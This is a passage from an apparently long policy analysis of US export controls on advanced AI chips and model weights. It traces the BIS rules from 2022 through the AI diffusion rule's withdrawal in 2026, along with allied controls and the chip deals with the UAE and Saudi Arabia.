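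In 2022 AI was one concern among several, but by October 2023 the most advanced AI models had become the main one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) warned that these models could help with unmanned combat systems, target recognition and cyberattacks, which are all forms of misuse by a state. BIS came closest to expressing a general worry about AI when it replied only "BIS agrees" to a public comment that unmonitored AI and supercomputers could fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world.

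People concerned with AI risk had to work out for themselves how the controls would affect that risk. A quickly written forum post, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, listed questions about the effect on various global catastrophic risks. Ansari quotes Belfield's later description of the 2022 and 2023 rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". They may have been, but BIS included no condition about safety, so a Chinese laboratory with excellent precautions faced the same presumption of denial as a careless one.

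### A speech about the size of the lead

Critics found a broader purpose in a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that kept the United States only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said the recent controls on Russia had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and argued that this showed export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent harm.

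The difference between a fixed limit and a sliding scale grows with time. Under a sliding scale, the government raises the limit as American chips improve, and China gets each generation a few years late. Allen expected the Biden administration to keep its limits fixed so that the gap would widen. At the pace of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a limit set at the speed of today's best chip would be an eighth of the speed of the best chip available in a little over four years.

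One commenter on the October rule quoted Sullivan's speech as evidence of "a significant U.S. policy shift". BIS replied that his remarks had previewed the policy and that the controls were consistent with it. *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called damage to China's chip and supercomputer industries "clearly the point". CSIS's *Seismic Shift* described the rule's objectives, taken together, as an attempt to limit China's progress in microelectronics for the foreseeable future. Allen, who approved of the policy, called it "strangling with an intent to kill". Thornhill (2022), in *China and the US Remain Locked in Mutually Assured Co-operation*, quoted Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who expected similar action on quantum science and biotechnology.

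The critics were right that BIS set out to hold back entire industries, but that doesn't prove that its goal was commercial or general technological dominance. An official with purely military aims would choose the same policy if they believed that China's army could obtain any chip a Chinese company could buy or make. The rule also left most of the chip trade alone. Allen contrasts it with the controls on Russia, which he says were meant to cause a recession. Sullivan told the Brookings Institution in April 2023 that the measures were tailored, and not the "technology blockade" that Beijing called them.

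The treatment of YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, is harder to explain on narrow military grounds. Apple had been considering the company as a supplier for iPhones sold in China, and Allen thought the rule was intended to close its most advanced factories. BIS argued that advanced storage chips have military uses. But if it counts every advanced chip as military, distinguishing a military purpose from a general one makes little practical difference.

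### The A800, the H800 and the October 2023 rule

Because a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the links. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400, followed in 2023. Both chips kept the full arithmetic speed that BIS measured.

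Slower links matter when a company trains a large model, because it has to divide the work among many chips that constantly exchange results. But the slowdown can be modest. Suppose, hypothetically, that an H100 spends ten seconds of each training step calculating and one second exchanging results. An H800 would need 2.25 seconds for the exchange, so the step would take 12.25 seconds instead of 11, about 11 percent longer. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by having the chips calculate while they exchange data. DeepSeek later trained on H800s and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, used software techniques to make up for the slower links.

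BIS responded in October 2023, writing that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It did not name the A800 or H800 in its explanation. BIS removed the link-speed condition, as the National Law Review reported, although it mistakenly described the condition as retained in one reply to commenters. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license regardless of link speed. That threshold alone covered both of Nvidia's China models.

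Customers could still have avoided the 4,800 TPP limit by buying more of a smaller chip, so BIS added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, the density test covered a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimeters, which has a density of 6. Two of these chips have the same total TPP as one chip at the limit.

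BIS also created a middle tier for data-center chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could ship these to China 25 days after notifying BIS, provided BIS didn't object and the buyer wasn't military. The same procedure applied to very fast chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as the best gaming cards.

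Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just below the middle tier. Its TPP of 2,368 is under the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 limit for slower chips. The density test made this workaround expensive, because Nvidia had to use nearly as much silicon as in an H100 for a small fraction of the computing power.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | License needed for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
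|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the B300 has a 23.6-fold lead over the H20, but without the change its lead over the best chip China could buy would be only 3.54-fold. The 2022 rule set no ceiling on arithmetic speed as long as the links were slow, so it did little to secure the large lead that Sullivan wanted. In correcting the rule, BIS treated legal products as a workaround because they were good for training AI models, regardless of who trained them or why.

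The 2023 rule also closed a gap that Allen had identified a year earlier. The original controls depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese cloud company could, for example, buy extra chips for a data center in India and smuggle them home. BIS had since seen credible reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. It extended the license requirement to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated, and to many more countries through which chips might reach China. It also asked cloud providers how to regulate rented computing power, but did not settle the question.

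### Objections from companies and from Beijing

BIS received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule and responded to them when it published the 2023 rule. Some commenters argued that companies spend their revenue from China on research, so the controls would weaken the American lead they were supposed to protect. Others complained that the rule was too complicated, with tens of millions of products to check, and that BIS should have consulted industry properly and given more notice. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese factories stockpile equipment. Allen reported that the factories had already been stockpiling because they expected wider controls.

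A more basic objection was that China's military systems mostly use older chips made in China, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that some weapons don't need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design weapons do. If most weapons can do without the restricted chips, the military case for the controls depends on a few advanced weapons, the computers used to design them, and whatever AI adds to command and intelligence.

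Commenters also predicted that Chinese companies would gain from the controls. They expected China to flood the world with cheap older chips, and one wrote that the rule had already significantly helped Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS accepted that both effects were possible but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed and didn't make. That reasoning holds only until China learns to make them, as critics argued in September 2022.

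China rejected the military explanation for the controls. A foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and its commerce ministry said the controls used national security as a cover for protectionism. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to judge security decisions. In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) attributed American security strategy to a "Cold War mentality" and linked Sullivan's plans for technological leadership to that strategy.

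### The Netherlands and Japan

Both sides of the American debate agreed that the United States couldn't sustain the controls alone. A commenter told BIS that the country would struggle to maintain a large lead if it alienated its allies. Allen wrote in TIME's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* that the Cold War had shown how important it is for allies to share export controls. The danger was that Dutch and Japanese companies would sell China the machines that American companies no longer could. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) described the trade-off between acting alone immediately and taking more time to win allies' support. The administration had consulted its allies, but it imposed the controls before negotiating with them.

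In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished agreement on chipmaking equipment. Japan began to require export licenses for 23 kinds of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. These print chips with deep-ultraviolet light and are a generation older than the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the Dutch government already kept out of China. Neither government named China in its rule. Chinese factories had about seven months after the agreement to place orders before the Dutch rule took effect, though BIS had refused to give American industry a shorter delay.

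The United States soon sought tighter controls, and in October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories if they contained any American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines from the United States. This fits Triolo's account of reluctant allies, but the two allied governments did adopt controls. By the end of 2024 the most important foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment were working under rules similar, but not identical, to the American ones.

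### High-bandwidth memory, December 2024

The last large revision of the period, issued on December 2, 2024, mainly targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. The law firm summary *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. The rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (Covington, 2024) reports that BIS also claimed authority over more foreign-made products. This authority was essential for restricting the memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

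Memory was a sensible target because Huawei could design an AI processor and have SMIC make it, but still needed high-bandwidth memory. BIS set the limit at two gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of the memory stack, low enough to cover every type then in production. But the limits on finished AI chips didn't change, so Nvidia could sell China an H20 with high-bandwidth memory already attached without a license, even though Samsung needed one to sell the memory alone to a Chinese chip designer.

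BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, among others, from its new rules on foreign-made equipment because they had their own controls. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempted. The exemption rewarded cooperating governments and pressured governments without such controls. Holland & Knight (2024) reported that China responded to the rules by banning exports of several minerals to the United States.

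By this time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was openly trying to slow China's chip industry. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the December rules were intended to impair China's own production of advanced semiconductors, though it still connects that aim to weapons and military-civil fusion. When the Biden administration left office in January 2025, every major part of the 2022 policy was still in force and most of it was stricter. Officials still gave military reasons, while Beijing and many American critics saw an attempt to hold back a competitor. That month BIS wrote that it had designed the controls, including those of October 2022, against "malicious state and non-state actors in the PRC and elsewhere". In its 2022 explanation, BIS had focused on the Chinese state and had not warned about non-state actors.

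## The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule. It required a license to export the fastest AI chips to any country, whereas earlier rules had required one only for countries that concerned the US government. Under the new rule, BIS would approve sales to close allies in advance, limit the quantity sold to most other countries, and generally refuse sales to China. Companies had until May 15 to comply, so the next administration would decide whether to enforce the rule.

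### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's operative text in a database of AI laws, lists 18 partners in the first group besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company located and headquartered in one of these places could buy unlimited chips after signing a certificate that it wouldn't pass them on without permission. An Indian company's data center in Ireland would have needed a license.

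Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, including China, were at the other extreme and still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries fell in between. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, puts this middle group at more than 120 countries. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

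### The caps, converted into chips

For each country in the middle group, BIS would presume to approve licenses up to a total of 790,000,000 TPP from 2025 through 2027, and would refuse applications beyond that. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rounds this to 50,000 "advanced GPUs". The table converts the other allowances the same way.

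| Allowance | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 through 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| National cap after an agreement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Approved national company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

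The national cap covered all three years combined and excluded chips that had arrived before 2025. DeepSeek alone reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, roughly as many as the cap allowed a whole country. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, newer chips would use it up faster, and a country that bought only B200s would reach it at about 21,900 chips. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States. The rule included a list for governments that had done so, which was empty when the rule was published.

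Small orders needed no license and didn't count toward the cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, many of them from universities, hospitals and research organizations. This relaxed the rules for buyers in the Gulf, who had needed a license for any H100 under the 2023 rule.

The exemption would also have been easy to abuse. Thirty buyers in one country could together have imported 51,000 H100s a year, more than the national cap for all three years. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, and it wanted advance notice of shipments of about 200 H100s. But a network of shell companies, like the one Huawei reportedly used to order from TSMC, could have posed as 30 separate customers.

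### Where a trusted company could build

Cloud companies that wanted to build on a larger scale could apply to become validated end users, which BIS approves once instead of licensing each shipment. Companies headquartered in the first group could seek "universal" status, which let them build anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in first-group countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

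An American company with chips equal to one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could place up to 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance. Placing 70,000 in Malaysia would exceed that country's entire national cap, but BIS counted only licensed exports toward the caps, and shipments to a validated end user needed no license. Percentage limits favor the companies that are already largest, since a smaller American competitor with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 in Malaysia.

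A Malaysian company could seek "national" status, which covered one country at a time and came with the rising allowances in the table. One passage of the rule requires an agreement between the company's government and the US government for this status, while another says only that BIS may seek one.

The rule set out its conditions for approved companies in 19 paragraphs, none of which required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities. The companies had to report their chip holdings twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Their server rooms couldn't have windows, and each site needed either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would prove that the chips hadn't left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to travel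 between the chips and nearby secure servers. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server.

### The control on weights

The rule also imposed a worldwide license requirement on the weights of some AI models. It covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Two law firms describe this threshold, Kelley Drye in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) and King & Spalding.

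The threshold helps explain the size of the chip allowances. The small-order exemption was far too small for frontier training, but the national cap was large enough. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the 1,700 chips of a small order would take nearly five years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The 50,000 chips of a national cap, all in one data center, would take about 58 days.

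BIS dealt with that partly through the conditions on approved companies. Without BIS authorization, they could train a model above the threshold only in first-group countries and only for customers headquartered there. They could still run finished models for customers elsewhere. They could also fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular use) if this took no more than a quarter of the operations of the original training.

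Companies headquartered in the first group could receive controlled weights under a license exception and store them in secure facilities anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS would presumptively deny licenses for everyone else. A Polish bank could use a controlled American model over the internet but couldn't hold a copy. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad. If a French developer trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips, it would need BIS's permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

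The rule exempted any model whose developer published the weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved. If DeepSeek had published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, American companies could have sent closed models trained with less than that to the middle group without a license for the weights. This exemption is reasonable, since there is little point in withholding a capability that anyone can download, but it means the control could protect only the lead that the best closed models had over the best open ones.

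### Misuse, China and concentration

The control on model weights and the security standards for data centers had the most to do with misuse. BIS cited warnings from American intelligence and homeland security officials that AI could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction for non-experts, including non-state actors. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting. It also mentioned cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and barred approved companies from letting their chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data.

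These measures would have worked against someone who wanted to steal or buy a model, but would have done little about someone who only wanted to ask it questions, because BIS did not restrict online access. Under the rule, this access would be restricted only if the government placed equivalent limits on computing resources inside the United States.

Other parts were clearly about China, including the continued presumption of denial and the rule that still treated a Chinese company as Chinese when it built abroad. The national caps were also partly aimed at China, since a middleman can't divert more chips than a country receives. But preventing diversion doesn't fully explain the caps, because Switzerland and Malaysia had the same one, and a limit designed only to stop smuggling would have varied with the risk.

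The caps make more sense together with the limits on where companies could build. Of all the chip controls, the diffusion rule most directly aimed to concentrate compute. The White House wrote that the United States should "not offshore this critical technology" and that universal status would expand American leadership "while keeping frontier training at home." The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* also describes the aim of keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

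The safety argument for doing that is that thieves have fewer places to attack and inspectors have fewer to visit. The rule also somewhat resembles Belfield's proposal for an international agreement, because countries could get more chips by accepting safeguards. But those safeguards covered security and ties to China, not how carefully a country regulated AI, and China couldn't qualify whatever it did.

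### The case made by supporters

Biden officials presented the rule as a way to spread American technology without losing control of it. They thought foreign buyers would adopt American security standards if that was the only way to get large numbers of chips. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (January 2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explained that Washington could set conditions buyers would find hard to refuse because the United States and its partners dominated the supply of advanced chips. He also recognized that this advantage might not last, and that the rule could encourage countries to look for other suppliers.

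Anthropic asked BIS for a stricter version in April 2025. Its submission proposed lowering the number of chips that middle-group buyers could get without a license and spending more on enforcement. It also proposed letting countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. Lowering the exemption would have reduced the shell-company problem, but it would also have burdened honest buyers somewhat. Anthropic cited stories of smugglers who hid chips in false baby bumps and shipments of live lobsters. Nvidia called these tall tales and said that American firms should concentrate on innovation.

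### The companies that objected

Oracle, an American software and cloud company, attacked the plan before BIS published it. Its executive Ken Glueck warned in a blog post called *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent and hand that business to Chinese ones. Supporters replied that China had no AI chips to export. Huawei couldn't meet demand at home, and the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory made it harder for the company to expand production. A Malaysian company that hit its country's cap would therefore have had trouble finding a Chinese supplier.

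This reply seems strong for the three years that the caps covered, but it weakens as Chinese production grows. A government that felt rationed in 2025 might remember that once Huawei has chips to export, so Oracle's objection seems more plausible for the 2030s than for 2026.

On the day of the release, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a sweeping overreach, drafted in secret, that would do nothing for security and would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The gaming complaint was largely wrong, because a license exception let exporters send fast chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centers to any country outside Macau and D:5 without counting toward the caps. The charge of secrecy has more merit. The White House pointed to ten months of discussions with companies, Congress and allies, but BIS never published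 a draft for comment before it issued the rule.

Microsoft at first said it could meet the security standards. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to keep those standards but drop the numerical limits on middle-group countries. He argued that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland would doubt that American companies could supply them reliably, and that China would benefit. Universal status let Microsoft build data centers in all three countries, but 7 percent of its compute had to cover everything it did in each one, and a customer planning for ten years would still depend on a limit that Washington reviewed every year.

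Smith's objection deserves more weight than Oracle's or Nvidia's, because Microsoft was large enough to do well under a percentage limit. His proposal would also have separated the rule's two purposes, keeping the safeguards on data centers and model weights but no longer trying to control which countries the data centers were in.

### The governments in the second group

The European Commission objected on the day of the rule's release. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the officials responsible for technology and trade, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They wanted all member states to be able to buy advanced chips without limits. The rule split the EU's single market, which is supposed to let companies operate across borders on equal terms. A German company could buy freely for a data center in Germany, while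 a Czech company had to compete for a share of its country's cap.

The White House answered that the first group had strong systems for protecting technology, and that other governments could earn a higher cap. That explains why there was a list, but does little to explain why it included Spain and not Portugal. Polish officials, whose country is a NATO ally and hosts American troops, also objected publicly to the lower status. The cap might never have mattered in practice for a small economy, since few countries then had anything like 50,000 H100s, but governments cared about their ranking as well as the cap.

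The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), advised clients to start preparing for the rule, because it expected the concerns behind the rule to continue to motivate Trump officials. Those officials remained concerned about China, but they withdrew the rule.

### May 2025: BIS stops before it starts

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Jenner & Block reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation. The announcement added that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens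 of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a simpler replacement.

On the same day BIS issued three pieces of guidance. The first warned companies about Chinese AI chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models. BIS suspected that Huawei had made or obtained these chips in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use or deal in an item that they know is connected with a violation, and penalties could include prison. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* points out that this applies to any company anywhere, even if no American takes part. An early version of the announcement said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS soon softened this, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* gives the milder wording, that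 using them "risks violating" the controls.

The guidance was another answer to Oracle's fear that buyers would turn to China. The diffusion rule had relied on Huawei's chips being scarce, and the guidance was meant to make them legally risky as well.

Under the second piece of guidance, a company might need a license if it knew that its American chips would be used to train a model for a Chinese organization and that the model was intended for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The diffusion rule had depended on the model's size and the location of the customer's headquarters, both of which a cloud company can check. The new test depended on the customer's intentions and how much the provider knew about them. It interfered with fewer legitimate customers but was easier to evade, because a Chinese developer could train a general-purpose model and let the military adopt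 it later. The third piece of guidance covered how to recognize buyers who might divert chips.

The promised replacement didn't appear that year. In July 2025 the administration started a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems. *Promoting the Stack*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, says the program can be seen as a promotion-only alternative to the diffusion rule.

### Eighteen months on the books

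The announcement left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, where it stayed until November 2026. BIS came close to changing the rule in early 2026. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the regulation-tracking blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13. The government's regulatory agenda had described this final rule as rescinding portions of the diffusion rule and setting up a "more streamlined framework".

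Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was legally a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the Commerce Department to submit it to Congress, which could vote it down. Commerce said it had only described how it would use its discretion while it worked on a proper repeal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected this argument in May 2026. GAO found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect but that Commerce was acting as if it were gone, and that a blanket promise not to enforce it changed companies' obligations in practice. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take.

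The uncertainty may have left a gap in the controls on China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported in June that Chinese companies might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months. BIS had just confirmed that any company with a Chinese parent needed a license, wherever it was located. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

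The text of the diffusion rule suggests how a gap in the license requirements could have arisen. Since 2023, a separate provision had required licenses for Chinese-owned companies outside China. The diffusion rule narrowed that provision to slower chips, presumably because its new worldwide requirement already covered the fastest ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, someone reading the regulations literally could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license for the slower chips but not for the fastest. BIS could reply that ignoring the diffusion rule meant restoring the earlier provision in full. This is an inference from the text, and it doesn't show that anyone bought chips this way.

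### November 2026: what went and what stayed

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. The new rule ended the worldwide license requirement and, by Gayed's account, the national caps, the small-order exemption and the validated end-user scheme for data centers. It also removed the control on model weights and the provision extending that control to models trained abroad.

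Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts of the rule that survived, so Gayed's statement that BIS rescinded the entire rule is slightly too strong. One is a license exception that lets private companies move controlled chips between factories and warehouses during production, provided the final customers aren't in Macau or Country Group D:5. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which gives BIS authority over them whatever their destination.

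The second of these matters more. Authority over a chip doesn't by itself require its seller to get a license, but it lets BIS add a license requirement for a new country without first establishing that the chip comes under American law. BIS immediately added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had been in the diffusion rule's middle group. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States. BIS was again ranking countries, but on a smaller scale and this time with diversion as the stated reason.

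### The arguments that nobody answered

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew the rule over paperwork, lost innovation and offended partners, reasons that closely matched those of the rule's opponents. In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS said only that the diffusion rule had "never been enforced" and that it was now formally rescinding it. BIS didn't mention the diffusion rule in the press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

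These reasons apply to the caps on chips but have little to do with the control on model weights. In January 2025 BIS had said that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. In May it didn't say that this was mistaken or that another measure would address the risk. The companies' public objections had mostly concerned chips, and BIS could have met them while keeping the control on weights, much as Smith proposed keeping the security standards. The problem came back in 2026, when the government briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

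One possible defense of the withdrawal is that the rule's control on model weights wouldn't have achieved much. American developers rarely give foreign customers the weights of their best closed models, they have a commercial interest in guarding them, and a license requirement doesn't stop theft. On this view, the useful part of the rule was its security standards, which a domestic law could have imposed on data centers inside the United States as well. But Congress had not passed such a law when BIS removed the standards.

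The withdrawal also left open how much compute should be located outside the United States and its closest allies. The diffusion rule had set a crude limit, the same for Switzerland as for Malaysia, but any government could read the rule and work out how to get more. The Trump administration instead negotiated with one government at a time, beginning with the Gulf states the week BIS announced the withdrawal.

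## Chip sales to the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and spare land, and both governments want an AI industry to replace some of their oil income. Both also do a lot of business with Chinese technology companies. In 2023, BIS began requiring licenses for AI chips bound for the two countries because it feared that China would get the chips or be able to use them. Its stated policy was to presume approval for most applications, but the rule all but barred Nvidia's best chips from both countries, according to *Trump’s AI thaw*, published by ECFR, a European foreign-policy think tank. Major projects stopped or slipped, and Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few limits on their use.

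Less than three years later, the UAE's armed forces could buy the same chips without a license. Saudi companies still needed licenses but were getting them.

### G42 and Microsoft

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the company has drawn scrutiny for alleged links to China's military and intelligence services.

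In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had prepared for the deal by selling its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, describes a related agreement in which G42 promised Washington that it would stop working with China altogether in return for American chips.

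The conditions did less to address the company owner's financial interest in Chinese AI. Lawfare points out that the Chinese stakes went to another investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls. Removing Huawei equipment from a data center makes the chips inside safer from Chinese spying, but it doesn't end that interest.

### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf the same week BIS announced it was withdrawing the diffusion rule. On May 15, he and the Emirati president unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help run it. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* says American cloud companies could use it to offer fast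 service to nearly half the world's people.

The first gigawatt is a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the data center.

Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the UAE. If G42's 100,000 chips a year were all B200s, G42 alone would reach the diffusion rule's three-year cap for an entire country in about 80 days. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, tighten its controls on American technology, and finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

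Saudi Arabia had set up an AI company, Humain, that same week under the state's Public Investment Fund. Nvidia agreed to supply it with 18,000 GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. The Saudi deal did not follow a break with China like G42's. In 2024 the venture capital arm of Aramco, the state oil company, had joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

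### Exporting the American stack

The Trump administration argued that countries that can't buy American AI will buy Chinese AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House proposed exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, models, software, applications and technical standards to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. An executive order that day set up an AI exports program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers and the government supports the ones it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The plan also called for stricter enforcement against China, including the use of features that verify a chip's location.

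The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble* traces this change in the purpose of chip policy to a February 2025 speech in Paris, in which Vice President JD Vance made clear that the administration would drop Biden's safety-centered approach. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* calls the new policy a gamble that the revenue and innovation from competing with Chinese companies will outweigh a greater risk of leaks.

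Some evidence supports the doctrine. Chinese companies moved into the Gulf after 2023. The UAE's main government services platform runs on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese systems in the region would let Beijing conduct surveillance through foreign infrastructure.

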